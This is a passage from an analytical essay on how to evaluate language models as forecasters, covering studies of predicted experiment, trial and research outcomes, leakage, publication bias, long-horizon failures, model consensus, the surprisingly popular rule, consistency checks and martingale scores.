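A model can be as accurate as experts while making different forecasts. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large experiment about emotions and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, and the experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. Those two figures are compatible with any correlation from 0.55 to almost 1 between GPT-4's forecasts and the experts', so the two sets of forecasts could have been nearly the same or quite different.

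In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported that models predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy, but were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in the models' training data.

The strongest recent study, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), avoids that problem. Vivalt gave models the publicly registered research plans for 36 papers that first reported their results in 2026, and asked for the effect on each outcome, for a total of 1,459 questions. Effects were expressed in standard deviations of the outcome so that different outcomes could be compared. On the 21 papers released from May onwards, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared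 error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always forecasting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always forecasting zero. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time did so in 75 to 83 percent of cases.

Vivalt had no human forecasts of the same studies, so we can't tell from these results whether the models can predict anything that economists can't. The questions may also have been easier than average. Vivalt's pipeline drew 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth were usable, mostly because the papers reported no matching result. If researchers are more likely to report an outcome when it turns out as they hoped, a model that usually predicts success will score higher on the remaining questions than it would have on the full set.

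### Replications and clinical trials

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets on the unpublished results of 30 replications, which repeat published studies with new data. The machine traders were simple programs, not language models. They were trained on 402 earlier replications and used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' record. Markets that included both people and programs generally did at least as well as markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so these exceptions may be due to chance.

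A mixed market's price combines information from people and programs, so an evaluator testing a model needs a separate price set by people alone. Simple statistics are another baseline. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares a probability calculated from each field's published results with prices from markets in which academics traded before the replications. Both predicted the outcomes well, and the calculated probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated. A language model that predicts replications well may therefore be relying only on the tendency of results with weak statistics to fail.

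Clinical trials supply far more questions. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants submit predictions before a three-month window begins. The organisers score only predictions about trials whose first results appear during that window, so entrants can use any method, including unrestricted web search. The team also released two backdated question sets, one with 605 questions on 314 trials and the other with 857 questions on 240 trials.

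Most of the questions ask whether a drug did significantly better than the treatment it was compared with. On the later set of these questions, o3-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72 to 74 percent, on a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases. A small neural network trained on older trials scored 68 percent. On whether the trial met its stated goal, the same network scored 68 percent and no language model scored above 63. These language models are now several generations old. The comparison includes no expert forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the models can improve on what specialists expect.

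### Which machine-learning idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it consult older papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for the majority vote of five specialists.

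The experts did no better than chance, so copying their vote would have helped the system little. The percentages correspond to 29 correct answers for the system and 22 for the experts, but the system's accuracy on the pairs that the experts got wrong can't be determined from these totals. It must have been right on at least 7 of those 23 pairs, but random guessing would be expected to get 11 or 12 right. The evaluator needs to count the system's correct answers separately for the pairs that the experts got wrong and the pairs they got right.

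On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77 percent. Each pair came from a single published paper, and authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model could score well by recognising which idea was the authors' own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer idea had won or lost. On unpublished ideas, where publication bias could not help, the system scored 63.6 percent.

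GPT-4.1 may have had some skill even without the extra training. It scored about 52 percent, which the team describes as chance, but each model saw every pair in both orders, and the team counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, tossing a coin for each answer would have scored 25 percent.

An evaluator can rule out leakage by running new experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction in which the score moved for 82 percent of the 269 changes, and Kimi K3 for 69 percent. The proportion of variance shared by predictions and outcomes (*R*²) was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

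In Bansal and colleagues' data, Opus 5.5 predicted changes that were too large, as human forecasters did on the Social Science Prediction Platform. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates large changes, because when the real change was two units, Opus 5.5 predicted only 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. But a forecaster who cannot foresee everything should predict less than the largest changes that occur, and if the forecasts are the right size on average, that slope equals *R*². For Opus 5.5, *R*² was 0.49, so the outcomes averaged about 0.49/0.61, or 80 percent, of what it had predicted.

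Nobody had published an opinion on these ideas, so the models could not have copied one, although they could still apply general views about what tends to work. The study has no human forecasts. Asking a few engineers to predict the same 269 scores would have shown whether the models' predictions were more accurate than theirs.

### Surprising results

Scoring a model only on the studies that surprised the experts would break the earlier rule against choosing questions by whether the consensus proved wrong. It would reward any model whose predictions are less confident than the experts', whether or not those predictions contain any information about the results.

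Suppose that experts give each of 100 studies an 80 percent chance of finding an effect, and 80 of them do. An underconfident model gives every study a 60 percent chance. A model that can separate the more likely effects from the less likely ones gives 60 of the studies a 90 percent chance, and 54 of those find an effect. It gives the other 40 a 65 percent chance, and 26 of those do. The table shows each model's advantage over the experts.

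| Invented example | 20 surprises only | 80 expected results only | All 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid model | 0.280 | −0.120 | −0.040 |
| Discerning model | 0.101 | −0.007 | 0.015 |

The timid model looks almost three times as good as the discerning one when only the surprises are counted. Over all 100 studies, the discerning model does better than the experts and the timid model does worse.

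The remedy is to group the studies by something known before the results. For instance, the evaluator can take all the studies to which the experts gave a probability of 80 to 90 percent and score the model on every one, including those that turned out as expected. If the model outscores the experts in that group, it identified which of their confident forecasts were more likely to be wrong. The evaluator can also fairly group the studies on which the experts disagreed with one another, or those on which the model disagreed with the experts by more than a set amount.

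For effect sizes, the evaluator can group the studies by the experts' median forecast and compare squared errors. The formula for the best blending weight in the section on measuring what a model adds also works if *y* is the measured effect. The evaluator should use the shrunken expert forecasts as the consensus, because otherwise a model that merely predicts smaller effects will get a positive weight.

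### Problems with published results

Results often become public long before the paper does, through preprints, talks or press releases. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and also asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled none from the 39 papers that had passed the earlier screening, but did recall some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. The CT Open team checked 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on some of them, and found one doubtful case, a blurry LinkedIn photo of a conference poster.

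A drop in a model's score from earlier to later questions is weaker evidence of a leak. Wang and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 had seen some results in their earlier set, because its training data ran past that set's cutoff and it did comparatively well there. Its score for predicting whether trials met their goals fell from 80 percent on the earlier set to 58 percent on the later one. But GPT-5's score fell from 78 to 58 percent, even though its training data ended before both cutoffs, so most of Claude's drop probably came from harder questions.

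Journals also prefer positive findings. If 80 percent of the studies in a set found an effect, a model that always predicts an effect scores 80 percent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a project that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors. The researchers fixed their predictions and criteria in advance, and found that their first system's accuracy came from exploiting how common each answer was. After they adjusted for this, two later versions did no better than chance, and neither did a group of 15 experts.

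A published result can also be wrong. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that repeated studies in fields including economics, education and political science. When a published finding is a false positive, a model that has learned what journals print will score better than one that correctly predicts no effect. A test on published findings can therefore reward tracking consensus if researchers in a field tend to publish what they already believe.

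Part of the problem is ordinary sampling error, which an evaluator can correct for. A study's standard error measures how far its result is likely to be from the true effect by chance. Vivalt subtracted the square of the standard error from each squared forecast error:

adjusted error = (forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²

On the questions where this was possible, the adjustment reduced GPT-6 Astra's average from 0.024 to 0.015, so about 40 percent of its apparent error was noise in the studies. The adjustment cannot remove errors caused by biased design or selective reporting, for which the evaluator needs a second study. A reported result far from the forecast may at least be worth checking more closely. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, used the registrations of 22,107 trials to predict which group of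 patients would have more serious side effects. They suggest using such predictions to identify discrepancies between expected and reported safety results.

### A test built on registered studies

A better test would start when researchers register a study, before they have collected any data. Some journals accept papers at this stage and commit to publishing whatever the study finds, which removes much of the bias towards positive results.

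1. Choose studies by a rule that ignores their likely results, such as every suitable study that registers in a given quarter. Prefer short ones, since a survey experiment can report within months and a drug trial may take years.
2. Write the questions from the registered plan, with the outcome, the unit and the analysis fixed. Ask the researchers to report a number for every question, so that few questions are lost later.
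3. Collect forecasts from specialists before data collection begins, and record the median and the spread. Match the specialists to the subject, as *SciPredict* (2026) does for experiments in the natural sciences.
4. Record the model's forecasts on the same day from the same plan. Run it once without the specialists' forecasts and once with them.
5. Score the model against the specialists' median, the shrunken median, and a simple statistical forecast. Report the results for groups of studies that the specialists' forecasts defined in advance.
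6. Repeat a random sample of the studies with more participants, and check whether the model's edge survives when the repeated result replaces the original.

Getting enough studies is the hardest requirement. The 66 projects with results on the Social Science Prediction Platform took five years to accumulate. By the earlier formula for sample size, 66 yes-or-no results with probabilities around 80 percent would be enough to detect a model's advantage only if the experts were typically off by about 20 percentage points. Fewer studies are needed when forecasting effect sizes, because each result carries more information. Each of the CT Open sets has 240 or more trials, about enough to detect a gap of ten points, but no specialist has forecast them. Specialists could forecast the trials in a coming window, but data collection would already have begun, so the evaluator would have to exclude any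 trial whose interim results they might have seen.

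## Judging a model on questions that will not resolve soon

People often want an independent judgment on a question that will not resolve soon, such as whether a pension reform will reduce poverty by 2050 or which of two theories of ageing is right. An evaluator cannot score a model's answers to such questions, but can extrapolate from its record on resolved questions or use a test that needs no outcome.

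### Extending a record

A forecaster can apply the blending weight described earlier to questions that have not yet resolved. Suppose the best blend on several hundred resolved questions gave the model a third of the weight and the market two-thirds. If the market now gives a new event 40 percent and the model gives it 70, the blended forecast is 50 percent. The record supports that forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones in subject, horizon and available evidence, and if the same model answers with the same tools.

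An evaluator can see how quickly the weight shrinks by estimating it separately for questions that took a week, a month and a year to resolve. If the weight falls from 0.4 at a week to 0.2 at a year, neither figure is a reliable estimate for a question about 2050.

### Longer horizons

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that forecasters may learn habits from short-term forecasting that fail when they forecast decades ahead. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about 2050. Forecasters also get little chance to correct their habits for long-term forecasts, because the answers take a long time to arrive.

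A short-term record can even rank models in the wrong order for long-term questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to predict quantities such as a civilisation's treasury in Freeciv, a strategy game. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and gave a range of probabilities for later values. Their score added up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalised predictions that were far too high or too low. At 30 turns ahead, models that did better on general benchmarks tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.67). At 210 turns, they tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.42, 95 percent interval −0.72 to −0.02). American measles records from 1928 to 1962 showed the same reversal, with the correlation falling from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

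More capable models did worse where growth accelerated and then crashed. They recognised the growth and extended it further, so their upper estimates were much too high when it ended. On artificial series with steady growth and similar crashes, the more capable models did better. Knowing the subject helped only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.6, given Brazilian price data from the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still extended the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

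More capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions about the same game, so those questions did not reveal the problem. A record of only such questions could hide a serious weakness at long horizons.

Evaluators can sometimes break a long-term question into questions that resolve sooner. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a method of generating useful questions about long-term uncertainties such as the risks from advanced AI. The shorter-term questions may resolve in time to score, but their connection to the long-term outcome is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

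### Conditions, causes and theories

A *conditional question* asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. It resolves only if the condition comes true, so a model's record of resolved forecasts will include few questions with unlikely conditions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 account of open problems, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought that current systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how the systems compared with the average smart person. Matching superforecasters on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a model's conditional forecasts.

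An accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Alexander points out that a bad economy might both help the Democrats win and continue after the election. Suppose the economy has a 40 percent chance of being weak on election day. The Democrats win 80 percent of the time if it is weak and 40 percent of the time if it is strong. A recession follows 60 percent of weak economies and 10 percent of strong ones, whoever wins. A perfect forecaster would give a 39 percent chance of recession if the Democrats win and 19 percent if they lose, even though the election result does not affect the chance of a recession.

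Asking about weak and strong economies separately removes the illusion, because the chance of recession is then the same whoever wins. An AI system could do this for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background variables, which is far too many for a person. The method fails if the list leaves out an important variable, and outcomes won't show that it is missing. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* already directs customers to a separate tool for questions about their own choices, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well such causal forecasts work.

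The strategy game Freeciv offers a partial test, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) switched a civilisation's government to a republic in some games and added 500 gold to its treasury in others. All nine models showed a small average gain on forecasts about the changed games. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was almost the same with a condition that changed nothing (0.165) as without one (0.169), so the model was not just reacting to the word "if".

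Lee and colleagues describe the causal results as a demonstration. The game is also much simpler than the world, and the models' scores in it correlated at only 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Alexander argues that the difference in accuracy between ordinary and causal forecasts might still be similar in both settings, which would make the game useful for preliminary evidence.

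A forecasting record can help an evaluator choose between theories only where they predict different observations. In those cases, the evaluator can ask a model to predict experimental results under each theory, and score the predictions once the results are known. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics largely predict the same observations, so a forecasting record can do little to help choose between them.

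### Rare events and unfamiliar subjects

Rare events provide too few outcomes for a useful record. Suppose the consensus gives each of many possible disasters a 0.1 percent chance, a model gives each 0.3 percent, and the model is right. An evaluator using the earlier formula for sample size would need about 12,000 independent questions, including about 36 disasters that happened, for the model's expected edge to equal two standard errors.

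Simulations can produce many shocks, but early results give reason for caution. In forecasts of treasuries in the game Freeciv, a model had to name a figure that the outcome had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the outcomes fell below the model's figure at the longest horizons.

A good forecasting record may not carry over to a new subject either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, were among those who most underestimated AI progress over 18 months. AI experts did better but also predicted too little progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that people who had predicted AI's technical progress well did worse at predicting its politics and culture.

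AI forecasters made similar mistakes. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. One surprise is weak evidence of poor judgment, and some experts don't think there is a problem. Many questions about AI also depend on the same trend, so a long list of mistakes may amount to only one or two independent errors. But a good record on elections is a poor reason to trust a forecast of AI progress.

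### Agreement among models

Without an outcome, an evaluator might ask several models, or one model several times, and trust the answer they agree on. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families. The models could not search the web. They answered each yes-or-no question 25 times at each of two settings for randomness. The team then combined the answers from each model, and from all five models together, using five rules:

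- take a majority vote;
- choose the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by the answer's predicted popularity;
- choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, a rule explained below.

None of the five rules consistently did better than a single answer. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models on the more random setting.

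| Questions | Single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about events after the models' cutoffs | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |
| 100 about facts (BoolQ) | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| 100 about common sense (Com2Sense, four models) | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |
| 35 at expert level (Humanity's Last Exam) | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |

On the later events, the five rules scored between 41 and 55 percent, and guessing would score about 50. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The single answers were no better than guesses, so there was almost no knowledge for voting to combine. The result does not show how voting would affect current systems that do their own research, such as the AIA Forecaster, which combines ten forecasts.

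Two other rows of the table need careful interpretation. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had got wrong, which helps to explain scores far below 50 percent. On the common-sense questions, voting lowered the accuracy of three models by almost the same amount, 23 to 24 points. That would require many close votes, but the majority answer changed between the two settings in only 1.5 percent of cases. A data-processing error may explain part of the drop.

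The stronger evidence against relying on agreement is that models share mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Because errors are correlated in this way, 125 votes may amount to very few independent opinions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The questions had no right answers, so the models could not have agreed by knowing them. A simple shared habit, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, could have produced the agreement. The experiment shows that models can agree without evidence, but it does not measure how often they do so on real questions.

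The models were also better at predicting other models' answers than at answering correctly. Agreement among five models on an unresolved question may show only how models tend to answer it. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

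Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Suppose that 80 percent of people say yes and 20 percent say no:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by people who answered yes | 95% | 5% |
| Prediction by people who answered no | 80% | 20% |
| Average prediction | 92% | 8% |
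| Actual votes | 80% | 20% |

"No" gets 20 percent of the votes, more than the 8 percent people predicted, so the rule chooses it. The people who know the answer also know that most others will get it wrong, and their predictions and votes together reveal the mistake.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains the rule through possible worlds. Suppose people are asked whether a famous city is the capital, and 90 percent would say yes in a world where it is, while 70 percent would say yes in a world where it is not. People who are unsure which world they are in will predict between 70 and 90 percent. If the actual figure is 70 percent, "yes" is less popular than they predicted, and if it is 90 percent, "yes" is more popular. The majority says yes in both worlds, but comparing the actual figure with the predictions identifies the right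 answer.

The method needs honest answers, unbiased predictions of other people's answers, and an informed minority that foresees the majority's error. People can meet these conditions. MIT reports that the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting in tests on subjects including state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. Prelec had earlier proposed rewarding people for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, which improves on scoring by agreement because it does not simply favour the majority.

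The rule failed with language models because they seem to lack an informed minority. Repeated answers from one model all draw on the same training, and models trained on similar text have similar gaps. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time, while on the other sets it was right about half the time. The 80 percent figure is partly due to the exam's questions being chosen because models find them hard, but a signal that changes direction between question sets can't identify the truth on a new question.

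*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the failure. It proves that, under its assumptions about language models, the surprisingly popular rule does worse than a majority vote on average.

An evaluator could still use the rule with human specialists on an unresolved question. If an unpopular view is more common than the specialists predicted, the consensus may deserve less confidence than the size of its majority suggests. Like any voting rule, this works only if some of the specialists already have evidence about the answer.

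### Probabilities that must fit together

Some errors are visible before a question resolves. If a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, the forecasts can't both be right. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the profit that such a trader could guarantee as a measure of inconsistency. They applied ten rules, including these:

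- negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1;
- rewording: P(A) = P(the same question in other words);
- conditional: P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B).

They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on related questions. After the original questions resolved, they compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

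| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general academic test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets. The ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than an academic test unrelated to forecasting, although a second measure of inconsistency raised their correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered few forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by chance. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Consistency may therefore have been a sign of skill in these models rather than a cause of it.

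The simple checks may be too easy for newer models. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100 percent. The conditional check is probably more useful, since models have struggled with conditional forecasts. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will help show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

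Consistency checks cannot identify a forecaster who copies market prices. Traders profit by removing contradictions between those prices, so the copied forecasts will usually be consistent too. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent also passes the negation and rewording checks without knowing anything.

### Revisions that should not be predictable

Another check concerns how forecasts change. If you give an event a 70 percent chance today but expect to give it 80 percent tomorrow, you should say 80 percent now. New evidence may move a forecast up or down, but the average expected change should be zero. This is the *martingale property*:

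expected later probability = present probability

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about a question. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step. The team then fitted this line across many questions:

change in probability = *M* × starting probability + constant

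The slope, *M*, should be zero. A positive slope means that forecasts that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than forecasts that start low, so the reasoning tends to reinforce the starting view. If *M* is 0.04, for example, the average change in forecasts that start at 80 percent is 2.4 points higher than in forecasts that start at 20 percent. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates about values.

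On forecasting questions, Brier scores were worse where *M* was further from zero. Where *M* was zero, step-by-step forecasts scored slightly better than always answering 50 percent, and where it was 0.04 they scored worse. The other subject with recorded outcomes was whether a conference accepted a paper, where the study did not show that *M* predicted accuracy. The team suggests that acceptance decisions are too noisy, but these decisions are also expert opinions, which makes them a poor test of truth.

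A positive slope does not show whether the first forecast was too cautious and reasoning improved it, or the first forecast was good and reasoning made it overconfident. Random errors in measuring the starting probability would tend to make the slope negative, so they can't explain the positive results.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model that answers repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. The model's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, because its own answers are not new evidence about the world.

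A forecaster can pass the martingale test by never changing its forecasts, which gives a slope of zero however much evidence it ignores. A model that copies a market price will also pass if the price has no predictable drift, which is roughly true of active markets. An evaluator can use the test to find faulty reasoning, but needs the crossed experiment described earlier to tell whether a model responds to evidence or opinion.

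### Misconceptions and surprising truths

Another substitute for an outcome is a settled question that many people get wrong. The best-known test that uses such questions is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health and law, and many are about popular misconceptions. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they had learned common falsehoods better. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the questions and answers have been public for years.

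Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used a similar contrast to study models during training. They showed a model correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to label claims by how true they sound would get these wrong.

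Performance did not improve steadily during training. Saved versions of the open model OLMo 3 switched between labelling by truth and labelling by plausibility. On another test in the same study, which contrasted arithmetic with copying a pattern, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent, then 0, then 82 within a small part of its training, while its results on standard tests stayed stable. Developers had not yet adjusted these models for users, so the switching may not occur between released versions. It is still a reason to repeat a test on each new version instead of assuming that an old record applies.

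A model can pass tests like these by copying experts. For example, until radar measurements in 1965, astronomers believed that Mercury always kept the same side towards the Sun. A model that now describes Mercury's rotation correctly may only be repeating the astronomers' later correction, so its answer cannot show whether it would have doubted them given only the evidence available in 1960.
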